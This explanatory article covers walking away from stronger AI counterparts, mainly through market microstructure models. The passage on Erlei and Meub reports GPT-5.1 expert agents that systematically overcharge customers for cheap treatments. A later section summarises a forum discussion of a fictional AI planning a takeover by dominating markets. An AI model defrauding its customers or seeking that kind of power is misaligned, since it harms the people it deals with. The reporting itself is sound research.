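# Exit and withdrawal as a defense against more capable AI

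## What it means to withdraw from a stronger AI

Exit, or withdrawal, means declining to deal with another party or ceasing to deal with them. It is one defense people have against an AI that does something better than they do. Chess is the simplest case. Stockfish, a free chess program, plays far better than any human being, and a person who bet $100 a game against it at even odds would lose nearly $100 a game. But anyone can decline the bet and lose nothing, however strong the program becomes. People who decline can still use Stockfish in other ways, and many players use it to find their mistakes in games against people of their own level.

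AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf over many steps, now trade, haggle and argue. For the purpose of deciding whether to walk away from an interaction, a more capable AI is an AI, or a person or firm using one, that reliably does better than its counterpart in that interaction, whatever its general ability. A program that nobody can beat at chess may be bad at negotiating the price of a used car, and a poor negotiator with a good AI model may well be the stronger party.

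The choice comes down to a comparison. Write *v* for what a person expects to get by staying, *a* for what the next best thing would bring, and *c* for the cost of leaving. Leaving pays when

*a* − *c* > *v*

In the chess bet, the value of playing (*v*) is close to −$100, while the value of the alternative (*a*) and the loss from leaving (*c*) are both zero. A stronger engine can push *v* down to the full stake, but it doesn't affect *a* or *c*. Most real cases are harder because the alternative is poor or leaving brings a large loss. Some people are captive participants, who either cannot leave or would lose more by leaving than by staying and being beaten.

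### Exit, voice, resistance and regulation

The word "exit" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) what people do when a firm, organization or state they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to fix things by complaining or proposing a change, which he called voice. Two other responses are resistance, which means obstructing the other party while still in contact with it, and regulation, which means that a public authority imposes rules on it.

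Suppose an AI agent sets the prices in an online shop and charges regular customers more than new ones. A customer can exit by buying elsewhere, use voice by writing to the shop to object, or resist by opening fake accounts to confuse the pricing. A consumer authority can regulate by banning the practice.

Exit is attractive when the other side is stronger because it is the only one of these responses that needs neither skill nor anyone's agreement. Voice can mean arguing with a persuasive AI, and resistance can mean trying to trick a clever one, so both can put the weaker party in the kind of contest it loses. Regulation needs an authority with the power and the will to act.

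The drawback of exit is that it conveys little information. A shop owner who loses customers learns that something is wrong, but could also have learned what it was from a complaint. Hirschman's example was a public school in decline. The parents who care most about quality, and can pay, move their children to private schools. The school then loses the people who could have pointed out its failings, and because it is publicly funded, their departure gives it no financial reason to improve. The children who remain may be worse off than if nobody had been able to leave.

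Hirschman at first expected easy exit to weaken voice in general, and noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. But in East Germany in 1989, growing emigration led people who wanted to stay to demand change in the streets, and Hirschman acknowledged in a 1993 article that exit and voice can work together.

### Two ways in which leaving helps

Leaving can cut off the harm, as it does with the chess bet. This works for one person acting alone, whatever the other party wants or does next. The prospect of losing people can also make the stronger party behave better, but only if that party gains something from the people it deals with, it connects their leaving with its own conduct, and enough of them are ready to go. Stockfish runs the same way whether or not anyone plays it, so a boycott would deter nothing.

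Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* models the deterrent as a game. Exit is costly, and an organization's leaders can prevent it by choosing a suitable policy. Voice is also costly, but it gives members a share of the surplus from avoiding exit. In such a model, the threat to leave can influence the leaders' policy without anyone leaving.

Customers who leave can protect themselves without making the shop lower its price. Suppose the shop pays $20 for a kettle that sells for $30 elsewhere, and its AI charges 100 regular customers $40. Each customer who leaves saves $10, whatever the others do. The shop would make a total profit of $1,000 if it charged all 100 customers the fair price of $30, while at $40 it makes $20 from each customer who stays. The high price is therefore less profitable only if more than half of the regulars leave. If 30 leave, they avoid the high price, but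 the other 70 still pay it. If 60 would leave, the shop does better to lower its price, which also benefits customers who could never have left.

### Four conditions for leaving to work

Leaving protects a person if they notice that they are losing, can close the channel through which the harm reaches them, have a tolerable alternative, and can bear the consequences of leaving even if others stay. The chess bet meets all four conditions, but many ordinary situations do not.

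Either side can avoid a bet by declining it, but people can't always avoid a credit bureau by refusing to deal with it. Lenders and landlords supply the entries, so the bureau may have a file on someone who has never dealt with it, and a mistake in that file can stop them from getting a flat.

Somebody who cannot tell a bad deal from a fair one has no reason to leave, and the difference can be hard to notice. A driver whose mechanic needlessly replaces a part may pay the bill and come back next year. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found something similar with AI agents. The company, which develops the Claude models, had Claude agents buy and sell the belongings of 69 of its employees in four parallel versions of an office marketplace. In two of the versions, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item,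 an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even-handed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The participants were volunteers and the sums were small, so people might be more alert with a salary or a house at stake.

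Customers of a town's only pharmacy may know they are overpaying, but they keep paying because they have no tolerable alternative and would otherwise go without medicine. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, build a model in which the lack of a tolerable alternative can be defined exactly. Pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. A player who cheats a cooperator gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. If both cooperate, each gets *R*, and if both cheat, each gets *P*, where *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Some people act through a "moral AI" that can only cooperate, and others through an AI that leaves them free to cheat. In the basic version, nobody can decline a match, so selfish players exploit the users of moral AI.

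Ao and Wu then let players refuse a match after seeing which AI the other side uses. In one possible outcome, everybody adopts moral AI and refuses to play anyone who has not, which ends the exploitation. But refusing makes sense only if its payoff is higher than *S*, the payoff from being cheated. A player who would lose 2 by being cheated should refuse if they would lose nothing by refusing, but should accept being cheated if they would lose 5. Even when players can refuse, the model has other equilibria in which selfish players keep their advantage.

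The last condition concerns other people. A parent may want to quit the messaging app that the other parents in a school class use to arrange everything, and may know of another app that works just as well. Nobody would lose anything if the whole class moved, but a parent who moves alone misses the notices. How much a parent loses by leaving therefore depends on what the others decide.

### Harms that need no consent

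All of this applies to harms that require some cooperation from the person harmed, such as a signature, a trade, an open account or a few minutes of attention. Theft, hacking, physical force and pollution require none, so refusing to cooperate does not prevent them.

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) begins a model with a superintelligent AI that wants zinc belonging to humans and can either buy it or steal it. Refusing to sell prevents only the purchase. Thompson treats pollution as theft too, since it lowers the value of what people own without compensating them. An AI too strong for any government to punish is still hypothetical. Withholding consent would no longer protect people from such an AI, so whether they could restrain it by fleeing to a rival or producing less is a question about deterrence.

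How much a stronger party can take by force depends on what it wants. Grace (2023), in *We don’t trade with ants*, responds to the common argument that a powerful AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. Ants could do a good deal of useful work for people, such as clearing buildup from pipes or chasing other insects off crops, but people cannot get that work by force; they can only kill the ants and take their crumbs. On Grace's account, humans fail to trade with ants because the two cannot communicate, an obstacle that would not arise between humans and AI. Grace also grants that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point. Withholding work would then put little pressure on them. The weaker party can also come to harm just by being in the way, as ants in a kitchen do, without being offered any deal it could refuse.

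Fraud and blackmail are borderline cases. A fraud needs its victim's agreement, so refusing would stop it, but the victim does not know there is anything to refuse. Fraud therefore belongs with the failures of noticing. A blackmail victim knows what is going on and can refuse, but refusing triggers the harm, so the freedom to refuse offers very little protection.

### What AI agents could do by late 2026

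Persuasion is the clearest existing case of an AI advantage over people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal and then discussed it in writing with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI was more persuasive than the human experts, including elite debaters, even though the experiment offered the most persuasive humans large cash incentives and time to prepare. The setting matters a great deal. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that a single open conversation with an AI assistant about universal basic income moved people by about half a point on a five-point scale. That was ten times the effect of eight weeks in which an AI slipped arguments on the subject into other conversations.

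In bargaining, the strongest results come from AI models facing other AI models. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a fairly small language model trained as a buyer. It kept 84% of the surplus in the deals it closed, where the surplus is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. OpenAI's much more general GPT-5.4 kept 44%. If a seller would take $60 and the buyer would go to $100, the trained model would pay about $66 and GPT-5.4 about $82. Such gains can come largely at the other side's expense. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), buyers facing the larger sellers lost 88% and 93% of what those sellers gained from training at one learning rate. At a higher rate, the buyers lost closer to half of what the sellers gained, and the two sides together were better off.

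The evidence is thinner when the opponents are people. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which groups of humans and groups of language models reached similar total gains. The models did so by making cautious offers that others usually accepted.

People already treat supposed AI counterparts differently. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 participants bargain in groups of three over 12 points, and any two could close a deal without the third. All the players were human, but some were labeled "AI". In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less. They took part in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for players labeled human. This exclusion explained only 29% of the earnings gap, and worse terms in the deals they joined explained the rest.

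The advantage is hardest to find in trading, at least for agents built on general language models. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested six small and mid-size models in 91 runs over three periods of the American stock market. No run showed a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles explained, and the agents' choices did no better than random stocks from the same sector. Wang also shows how easily a timing error can make a strategy look profitable. A simple rule for trading on company news earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, which let the rule act on news from after the market had closed. With the correct publication times, it lost 0.067% per trade.

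*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports similar results with live prices for two fleets of agents. One fleet consisted of 3,505 accounts that traded users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days, and the other traded mostly with simulated money. Neither could predict which way prices would move, and the second fleet lost money and did worse than a comparison group of retail traders. Larger models or specialized trading systems may do better. An ordinary investor who left the stock market to avoid agents like these would give up its returns even though the agents have no measurable edge.

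## Why traders leave a market when the other side knows more

If an AI trader had a reliable edge, the people trading against it would have good reason to leave, even if it never lied to anyone. The problem is adverse selection, the tendency of a better-informed party to accept only the deals that are bad for the other side. A trader who knows that a share is worth $60 will buy it for $50 but won't sell it for $50. Someone who offers to buy or sell at $50, thinking it a fair price, will therefore only sell to that trader and never buy from them.

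### Used cars

The best-known account of adverse selection, Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), describes a used-car market in which owners know how good their cars are but buyers can't tell one car from another, so every car sells for the same price. In a dollar version of the example, owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $20,000, with every value equally common. Buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does, so every sale could benefit both sides.

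Suppose the going price is $12,000. Only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell, so the cars on offer are worth $6,000 to their owners on average, and $9,000 to buyers. A buyer who works this out won't pay $12,000. If the price falls to $9,000, owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average car still on offer is worth only $6,750 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars sell.

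If owners knew as little as buyers, all the cars could sell for between $10,000 and $15,000, and each sale would create $5,000 of value on average. Buyers who stay away avoid overpaying, but that value is lost, and owners of good cars are left with cars they can't sell for what they're worth. Akerlof's cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated customers lose and the honest business that bad sellers drive out.

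The buyer can also be the better-informed party. Akerlof uses the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 had so much trouble buying medical insurance. Applicants know more about their own health than the insurer does. When the insurer raises the premium, the healthiest people drop out, the remaining customers cost more to cover, and the new premium is too low again.

Real car markets do not collapse, however. *Adverse selection is NOT the problem* (2005), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that a buyer can have a car inspected or buy one with a certificate, which removes much of the seller's advantage. This works because a mechanic can learn about as much about the car as its owner knows. An investor facing an AI that forecasts prices better than anyone else has no comparable way to check a trade, unless they can hire an equally good AI.

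### When an offer is a reason to refuse

In Akerlof's market, both sides could gain from a sale. The case for refusing is stronger when a trade is purely speculative, meaning that each side trades only because it hopes to be right about the price. One side's gain is then the other's loss, so the other side's willingness to trade is evidence against trading. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) formalized this idea as the no-trade theorem in *Information, trade and common knowledge*. Under certain conditions, private information never gives people a reason to trade, even if it leaves them with very different opinions of an asset's value.

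The theorem has four premises:

- People have already made every trade that is useful for other reasons, such as insurance.
- Nobody enjoys risk for its own sake.
- Everyone agrees on how to interpret any given piece of information.
- It is common knowledge that the trade is possible and acceptable to both sides. Each side knows this, knows that the other side knows it, and so on without end.

Milgrom and Stokey mention that a colleague named the result after Groucho Marx, who joked about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member.

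Their example is a one-dollar bet between two people, here called Ann and Ben. Ann's chance of winning depends on which of five signals has occurred, and Ann and Ben each learn only partial information about which one it was.

| Signal | How likely it is | Ann's chance of winning | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
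| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose signal 3 occurs. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, and Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3. Given what they know, each has a two-thirds chance of winning. If each considers only their own evidence, both accept.

But Ben would refuse after signal 1, because he would know that Ann was the favorite. So if Ann knows that the signal is 1 or 2 and Ben accepts, it must be 2, where she usually loses, and she should refuse. By the same reasoning, Ann would refuse after signal 5, so Ben should refuse whenever he knows that the signal is 4 or 5. After signal 3, Ann knows that the signal is 3 or 4, and that Ben would refuse if it were 4. If he accepts, she can infer that it is 3, where the bet is even. She has nothing to gain, and if she dislikes risk at all, she should refuse.

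Ann needs several steps of reasoning to see that she should refuse the bet. Milgrom and Stokey also describe a half-sophisticated Ann, who asks whether Ben's own evidence would lead him to accept after both signal 3 and signal 4. It would, so she concludes that she can learn nothing from his acceptance, and she takes the bet. Someone who declines all speculative bets with better-informed people gets the same protection without this reasoning.

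The premises also show why speculation is so common in practice. Two people who interpret the same news differently can keep betting against each other if each is confident of being the better judge. An amateur who believes they understand a company better than an AI does will not take its offer as a warning. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), another blog post, objects that the theorem assumes everyone can already calculate the correct market price. That is a lot to assume, especially of the weaker party.

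AI agents don't reliably draw the right conclusion either. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both sides of a market for expert services, such as repairs or medical treatment. Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert knew which. Solving it was worth $10 to the customer, but the cheap treatment solved only small problems. A customer who stayed out of the market got $1.60.

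In a single round with no rules against cheating, experts told to maximize their own payoff always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Experts given no goal did the same. None of their customers bought anything, which was the right decision at those prices.

Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down and nearly all the customers came back, although the cheating continued. A customer who always gets the cheap treatment has a 50% chance of a $10 benefit, so buying beats staying away only if the price is below $3.40, but the selfish experts' higher price stayed at around $4 to $6. When customers could recognize individual experts, the four customers in a market earned a total of $55 over the game. They would have earned $102 by staying away. When the experts were anonymous and prices tended to be lower, they earned $160. Erlei and Meub conclude that the customer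 agents looked at how low the prices were and ignored what the experts stood to gain by cheating.

### AI traders with unequal computing power

The no-trade theorem is about differences in information. Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, remove those differences and ask whether two AI agents that differ only in computing power can reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy alone. Each agent commits in advance to an endlessly repeating sequence of moves, and an agent with more computing power has a longer repeating pattern.

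Li and Deng illustrate this with Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If the players repeat patterns of the same length, the patterns line up the same way every time. Whoever wins half the rounds or fewer could have chosen a pattern that wins every round, so at least one player can always gain a lot by switching. If one pattern has two moves and the other has three, every move in one is eventually paired with every move in the other, so only the overall mix of heads and tails matters. In an example with these lengths, either player could gain at most one-sixth of a win per round by switching. This gain can shrink toward zero as the patterns get longer.

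Agents with nearly equal but never identical power can reach an equilibrium in any finite two-player game, while agents with identical power sometimes can't. Li and Deng interpret an equilibrium as "no trade" and the failure to reach one as "trade". They therefore warn that slightly unequal AI agents, all using their full power, could cause a "silence of the market". If agents can instead pretend to be weaker than they are, Matching Pennies never reaches an equilibrium, because one of the players can always gain at least a third of a win per round by switching strategies.

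The theorem is sound, but the step from equilibrium to a market where no one trades is only an analogy. Two players in an equilibrium of Matching Pennies still play every round. The main result also covers only agents whose relative difference in power shrinks toward zero, so it doesn't show what a person should do when facing a far stronger AI.

### How a dealer charges for the risk

In many financial markets, people trade with a dealer, who offers to buy at one price and sell at a higher one. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, show that adverse selection alone can produce this gap, called the spread. The dealer in their model has no costs, and competition keeps the dealer's profit at zero, but the dealer loses money to informed traders and has to recover it from everyone else. Glosten and Milgrom note that informed traders may have no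 secret information and just be unusually good at processing public information, so an AI that reads the same news as everyone else could count as one.

Take an asset that will turn out to be worth either $0 or $1, with equal chance. A share *m* of the traders who arrive know which it will be, and the others buy or sell at random for reasons of their own. The dealer sells at *h* above 50 cents and buys at *h* below it, so *h* is half the spread and the cost of one trade. Each informed trader takes ½ − *h* from the dealer, and each of the others pays the dealer *h*. The dealer breaks even when

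*m*(½ − *h*) = (1 − *m*)*h*

which gives *h* = *m*/2. If 10% of traders are informed, the dealer buys at 45 cents and sells at 55 cents. Out of 100 customers, the 10 informed ones take 45 cents each and the other 90 pay 5 cents each, and both sums come to $4.50.

*The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom* (2026) gives the textbook result in a more general form. The full spread is the share of informed traders multiplied by the gap between the asset's high and low values. If a stock could be worth $40 or $60 and 10% of traders were informed, the spread would be $2.

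The dealer cannot tell who is informed, so the spread depends on what the dealer believes. *A Limit Order Market with Uncertain Informed Trading Participation* (2026) models a market in which those who quote prices don't know whether any informed trader is present. In its simplest example, the spread is proportional to the probability they assign to an informed trader being present. A widespread belief that a superhuman AI was trading could therefore make trading more expensive for everyone, even if no such AI existed.

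Informed trading also reveals information, because dealers raise their prices when people buy and lower them when people sell. As prices approach the true value, the spread shrinks. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, doubling a small share of informed traders roughly doubles the spread at any given level of uncertainty, but prices then reflect nearly all the information after about a quarter as many trades. People who can wait may therefore avoid much of the cost of a single piece of news. Waiting would be less useful against an AI that kept finding new things to predict.

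### When the other traders can leave

So far the uninformed traders have paid whatever the dealer charged. Suppose instead that each of them gets some private benefit from trading, such as cash when they need it or protection against a loss, and leaves if the trade costs more than that. The following numbers are only an illustration. The benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 25 cents, so a trader stays only if their benefit is greater than *h*, and the share who stay is 1 − 4*h*. The dealer now breaks even when

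2*h*[*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − 4*h*)] = *m*

If 10% of traders are informed, the dealer might start at the old half-spread of 5 cents. A fifth of the uninformed traders then leave, because their benefit from trading is smaller than that. Informed traders now make up about 12% of those remaining, so the dealer has to charge 6.1 cents to break even, and more uninformed traders leave. The half-spread settles at about 6.5 cents, with 26% of the uninformed traders gone. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) describes the same two effects in a related model: the dealer loses more to informed traders, and fewer other customers remain to cover those losses.

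| Informed share of arriving traders | Half-spread if nobody can leave | Half-spread if others can leave | Uninformed traders who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 cents | 2.8 cents | 11% |
| 10% | 5.0 cents | 6.5 cents | 26% |
| 12% | 6.0 cents | 8.6 cents | 34% |
| 14% | 7.0 cents | 11.7 cents | 47% |
| about 14.6% (the limit) | 7.3 cents | 14.6 cents | 59% |

Above about 14.6%, each increase in the spread drives out enough uninformed traders to force another increase, until none are left and the dealer can't keep the market open at any price. A small rise in the number of informed traders can therefore close a market that was still serving about 40% of its uninformed traders.

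The limit depends on how much people need to trade. If the benefits ranged up to 50 cents, the market would stay open until half of all arriving traders were informed. Glosten and Milgrom prove that the market never closes if the uninformed will trade at any price, because the dealer can always charge them enough to cover losses to informed traders. They also give an example with 30% informed traders in which the dealer can still buy but has no break-even price for selling.

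A market that has closed tends to stay closed. Trading would have revealed what the informed traders know, so without it the dealer remains as uninformed as before. Glosten and Milgrom conclude that the market reopens only when the informed traders leave or their information comes out in some other way. They suggest that a dealer with some monopoly power could do better than a competitive one by accepting losses on some trades and recovering them on others.

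The cost of leaving depends on why a person trades. An uninformed speculator gets no private benefit from trading. In the illustration with 10% informed traders, the speculator loses 6.5 cents per trade on average and can avoid that loss by leaving, at no cost. A farmer who values protecting the price of a crop at 6 cents is also better off leaving, but gives up that 6 cent benefit. When the speculator leaves, the farmer is slightly worse off, because the dealer has one fewer customer from whom to recover its losses to informed traders.

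Uninformed traders lose much of the benefit of trading well before the market closes. If trading were free, they would gain 12.5 cents each on average. With 10% informed traders, this falls to about 6.8 cents, averaged over those who stay and those who leave. Most of the difference goes to the informed traders, and the rest is the benefit lost by those who leave. Just before the market closes, the average is about 2 cents. The informed traders also lose their profits when it closes, so in this model they would do better if there were fewer of them.

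### A superhuman trader

A discussion on the forum LessWrong takes this reasoning to its extreme. It follows the post *potential bottlenecks to taking over the world*, a fictional conversation with an AI planning a takeover. The AI expects only modest help from the stock market, which it considers too efficient, but some readers disagree. One argues that an AI with good enough predictions could make money on short-term trades until other people became afraid to trade and abandoned options first, then almost everything except long-term investments. The AI could then indefinitely collect a large spread on every trade that people still needed to make for economic reasons.

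The first half of this argument fits the models above. Speculators should leave first, followed by people with little to gain from trading. But the argument assumes a very large edge, which the language-model agents tested so far have not shown. Another comment imagines returns of 2% a day, which would turn $1 million into about $141 million in a year of 250 trading days. Other replies describe a limit that such returns would soon reach. If an AI discovers that a $10 stock will be worth $20, it can buy only so many shares before its own purchases push the price to $20. According to another reply, the AI could keep looking for new opportunities, and its advantage would last until the other traders left.

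The second half of the argument holds only if the AI becomes the dealer and keeps rivals out. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the spread covers the dealer's losses to informed traders, and competition leaves no profit. The AI might be able to keep human dealers out, since any who offered better prices would risk having the AI trade against them. But a second AI of similar ability could undercut it, so the claim that this would last forever depends on the AI having no equal.

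Even if the AI had no rival, customers' ability to leave would limit how much it could profitably charge. In the illustration above, a lone dealer who faced only uninformed traders would earn *h*(1 − 4*h*) per arriving customer. This is highest at a half-spread of 12.5 cents, where half of the customers leave. Above that, the dealer would lose more from additional customers leaving than it gained from charging the rest more. If every customer had to trade, nothing in the model would stop the AI from charging more.

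## Liquidity traders and others who cannot leave

The dealer in the last example could stay in business only while enough uninformed traders kept coming. Some of them trade whatever the price, because they need money by Friday or protection against a bad harvest. Liquidity traders trade because they need cash, a hedge or a change in their portfolio, not because they know something about the price. An AI with better forecasts than everyone else would earn much of its profit from them.

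The idea goes back to *The Only Game in Town*, a short 1971 article by the financial analyst Jack Treynor, who signed it "Walter Bagehot". In the article, as summarized in *The Only Game in Town Trader Description* (Brigida, 2022), a dealer faces informed traders, liquidity traders, and noise traders, who wrongly think they have special information.

A dealer earns money from both noise traders and liquidity traders. Noise traders, like the speculators in the previous section, lose nothing by leaving the market, but a liquidity trader who stops trading still has the need that brought them there.

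Forced sellers have the least choice. An investor who bought shares with borrowed money may get a margin call, the lender's demand for more cash, and have a day or two to sell. Hedgers, such as an airline that buys fuel in advance, trade to avoid a loss they couldn't afford. Pension funds have to invest contributions and pay pensions every month. Index funds promise to hold the stocks on a published list, so they have to buy a company's shares when it joins the list.

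Most of these traders have some choice about when or how much they trade. A pension fund can usually pick the day, and an index fund can buy a little early if it accepts some risk of drifting from its index. A household can trade less. Someone who buys shares once and holds them for 30 years pays half the spread when buying and half when selling, however good the AI on the other side is.

### What captives pay when others leave

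In the illustration from the previous section, each uninformed trader got a private benefit of between 0 and 25 cents from trading, and the market closed once about 14.6% of arriving traders were informed. Suppose that 20% are informed, but that half of the uninformed traders are captives who will trade at any price. With *h* again standing for half the spread, the dealer breaks even when

0.2(½ − *h*) = 0.8*h*[½ + ½(1 − 4*h*)]

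The left side is what the informed traders take. In the square brackets, the first ½ represents the captives and the rest represents the free traders who stay. The solution is *h* = 0.125, so the market stays open at a half-spread of 12.5 cents and half of the free traders leave. If nobody could leave, the half-spread would be 10 cents.

Out of 100 arriving traders, the 20 informed ones then make 37.5 cents each, or $7.50 in total. The 40 captives pay $5.00 of that and the 20 remaining free traders pay $2.50.

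The next table keeps the informed share at 20% and changes only the number of captives.

| Captives among the uninformed | Half-spread | Free traders who leave | Informed traders' profit per 100 arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.0 cents | none to leave | $8.00 |
| 50% | 12.5 cents | 50% | $7.50 |
| 25% | 16.7 cents | 67% | $6.67 |
| 10% | 35.7 cents | 100% | $2.86 |
| None | market closed | 100% | $0 |

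Traders who cannot leave can be much worse off when there are few of them. When only a tenth of the uninformed traders are captive, all the free traders leave, and each captive pays 35.7 cents to trade something worth 50 cents on average. The informed traders earn less than before, and all of it comes from the captives.

### How one informed trader hides among the others

The informed traders in this example all trade the same amount. A single powerful AI would more likely choose how much to trade, knowing that large orders reveal its presence. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models such a trader. The model has one insider who knows what an asset is worth, uninformed traders who place random orders, and competing market makers, who do the dealer's job. The market makers see only the net total of all orders and can't tell who placed them. When buying exceeds selling,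 the insider may be the reason, so they raise the price in proportion to the excess.

An insider who buys more shares of an underpriced asset profits on more shares, but also pushes up the price of all of them. Random orders from uninformed traders provide what Kyle calls camouflage for the insider's orders. The more random orders there are, the less market makers adjust the price in response to any given order, and the more the insider can trade.

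Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the asset's value, which measures how far it typically is from the price before trading starts. Let *u* be the standard deviation of the uninformed traders' net orders. When everyone trades once, the results are:

- The insider buys *u*/*σ* shares for every dollar by which the price is too low, and sells in the same way when it is too high.
- The market makers move the price by *σ*/(2*u*) for each share of net buying or selling.
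- The uninformed traders together lose *σu*/2 on average, and the insider gains the same amount.

The third result follows from the second. An uninformed order moves the price against the person who placed it, and the cost is the size of that move multiplied by the number of shares. The average cost over all possible net orders is *σ*/(2*u*) × *u*², or *σu*/2.

To see what happens when people leave, suppose there are *n* uninformed traders whose orders are independent of one another and typically involve *s* shares. Many of the purchases and sales cancel out, so net orders grow only with the square root of the number of traders, and *u* = *s*√*n*. Each trader then loses

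*sσ* / (2√*n*)

Suppose each uninformed trader orders 100 shares and the standard deviation of the share's value is $2. With 100 uninformed traders, each order moves the price by 10 cents a share and costs the trader $10, while the insider makes $1,000. If 75 of the uninformed traders leave, the market makers react twice as strongly to each order, so it moves the price by 20 cents a share and costs $20. The insider's profit falls to $500.

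The 75 who left save $750 in total. The 25 who stayed lose $250 more than before, and the insider loses the remaining $500. If those who left were noise traders, they gave up nothing of value, and their departure was good for everyone except the insider and those who couldn't leave.

Kyle's market never closes completely while some uninformed traders remain, because the insider trades less when there are fewer people to hide among. An AI that was the only one with its information would likewise do best to limit its trading. *Information and Learning in Markets*, a textbook (Vives 2009), also reviews the effects of competition among informed traders. In the single-round version of Kyle's model, four equally informed AIs competing would take $800 in total from the 100 uninformed traders, compared with $1,000 for one AI. Competition among AIs would thus reduce the losses of traders who cannot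 leave, but only by a fifth.

The insider in this model knows the asset's exact value. An AI would have only a forecast, so *σ* should measure the variation in the AI's forecasts rather than in the asset's value. If the forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 cents, each of the 100 traders would lose only $1. The language-model agents tested so far showed no ability to predict prices, so the traders' losses to them would be about zero.

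The other assumption is that people's needs are independent. In a crash, many borrowers get margin calls on the same day and have to sell. If the uninformed traders' orders always went in the same direction, each of them would lose $100 on average, however many there were. The market makers could still not tell whether the selling came from people who needed cash or from someone with bad news about the company.

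### Choosing when to trade

Many people who have to trade can still choose when. *A Theory of Intraday Patterns* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1988) uses the difference between traders with and without this choice to explain why trading is concentrated at certain times of day. Traders who can wait prefer to trade when many others do, because their own orders then move the price less. As more of them gather, this effect on the price shrinks further. Informed traders come too, since there are more orders to hide among, and if they compete with one another, each order may move the price even less.

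Choosing when to trade is a partial form of exit. The trader still faces the same AI in the same market, but avoids the hours when its advantage costs the most. Part of the saving comes at the expense of traders who can't choose. Suppose a day has four trading sessions, each with a new insider and new information, and the same $2 standard deviation and 100-share orders as before. Ten traders must trade in each session, and another 60 can choose. If the 60 spread themselves evenly, each session has 25 uninformed traders, who lose $20 each. If all 60 go to the last session, its 70 traders lose about $12 each, and the 30 who must trade in the earlier sessions lose about $32 each.

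Gathering lowers the insiders' combined profit from $2,000 to about $1,785. But someone who gets a margin call in the morning loses more than if nobody could wait.

This kind of protection depends on how the informed trader behaves. The example assumes that old information becomes useless by the next session. An insider whose information stays valuable can move its trading from one hour to another, and in some later models the cost of trading is then the same at any time of day. Round-the-clock markets may also weaken the protection, because without a closing bell there is no obvious time for everyone to trade together.

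### A levy from faster traders

Nobody has measured what a superhuman forecaster would cost ordinary investors, but researchers have a good estimate of what faster traders cost them. When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers at the old price may remain on another for a fraction of a second. Fast firms race to trade at the old price, while the firms that posted those offers race to cancel them. A firm that cancels too late sells too low or buys too high, and it recovers such losses by widening its spread.

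Ordinary market data show only completed trades, so they don't reveal who lost a race or whether there was one. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, puts the sample at 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, covering the stocks in the FTSE 350 index.

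Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute in the stock of each of the 100 largest companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about 20% of trading volume. Six firms had over 80% of the wins and losses.

The average race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price change. Together, though, races cost investors about 0.5 basis points of everything they traded, or 50 cents for every $10,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating races would reduce the market's cost of liquidity by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide.

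This evidence is about speed and tells us little about how much a better forecaster could take, because the winners only had to react to a public price a few microseconds before their rivals did. But the estimate shows that this kind of advantage can cost people money even if they have never heard of it. An ordinary investor has no reason to leave the stock market over 50 cents per $10,000 traded, and at that rate a pension fund that trades $1 billion of shares a year pays about $50,000 toward the races.

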